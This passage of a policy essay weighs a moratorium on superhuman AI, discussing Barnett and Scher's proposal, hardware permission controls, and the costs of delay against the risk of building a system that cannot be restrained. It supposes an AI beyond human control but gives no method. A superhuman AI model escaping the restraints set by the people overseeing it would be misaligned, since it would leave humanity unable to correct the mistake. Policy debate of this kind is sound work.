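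A ban on superhuman AI has the advantage that its enforcers face only companies and governments run and advised by people, as long as no one has built such AI. States have long experience of checking such opponents, with partial success, as with Europe's limits on government deficits. Once superhuman AI exists, enforcers might face a system that no institution has ever had to restrain. If limits do fail against a much stronger party, that is a reason to enforce the most important one while the parties are still roughly equal.

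The argument depends on how confident one is that nothing can bind a superhuman system. Barnett and Scher base this claim on the current state of the science, and their proposed moratorium would end if the science advanced enough. Someone more optimistic about alignment, or about chips that refuse to run without permission, might think that a joint project could reach that point sooner by building carefully. The consequences of being wrong also differ. An unnecessary ban would delay new medicines and other benefits, perhaps for decades, and people would die who could have been saved. If people built a system they could not restrain, they might never get a chance to correct the mistake.
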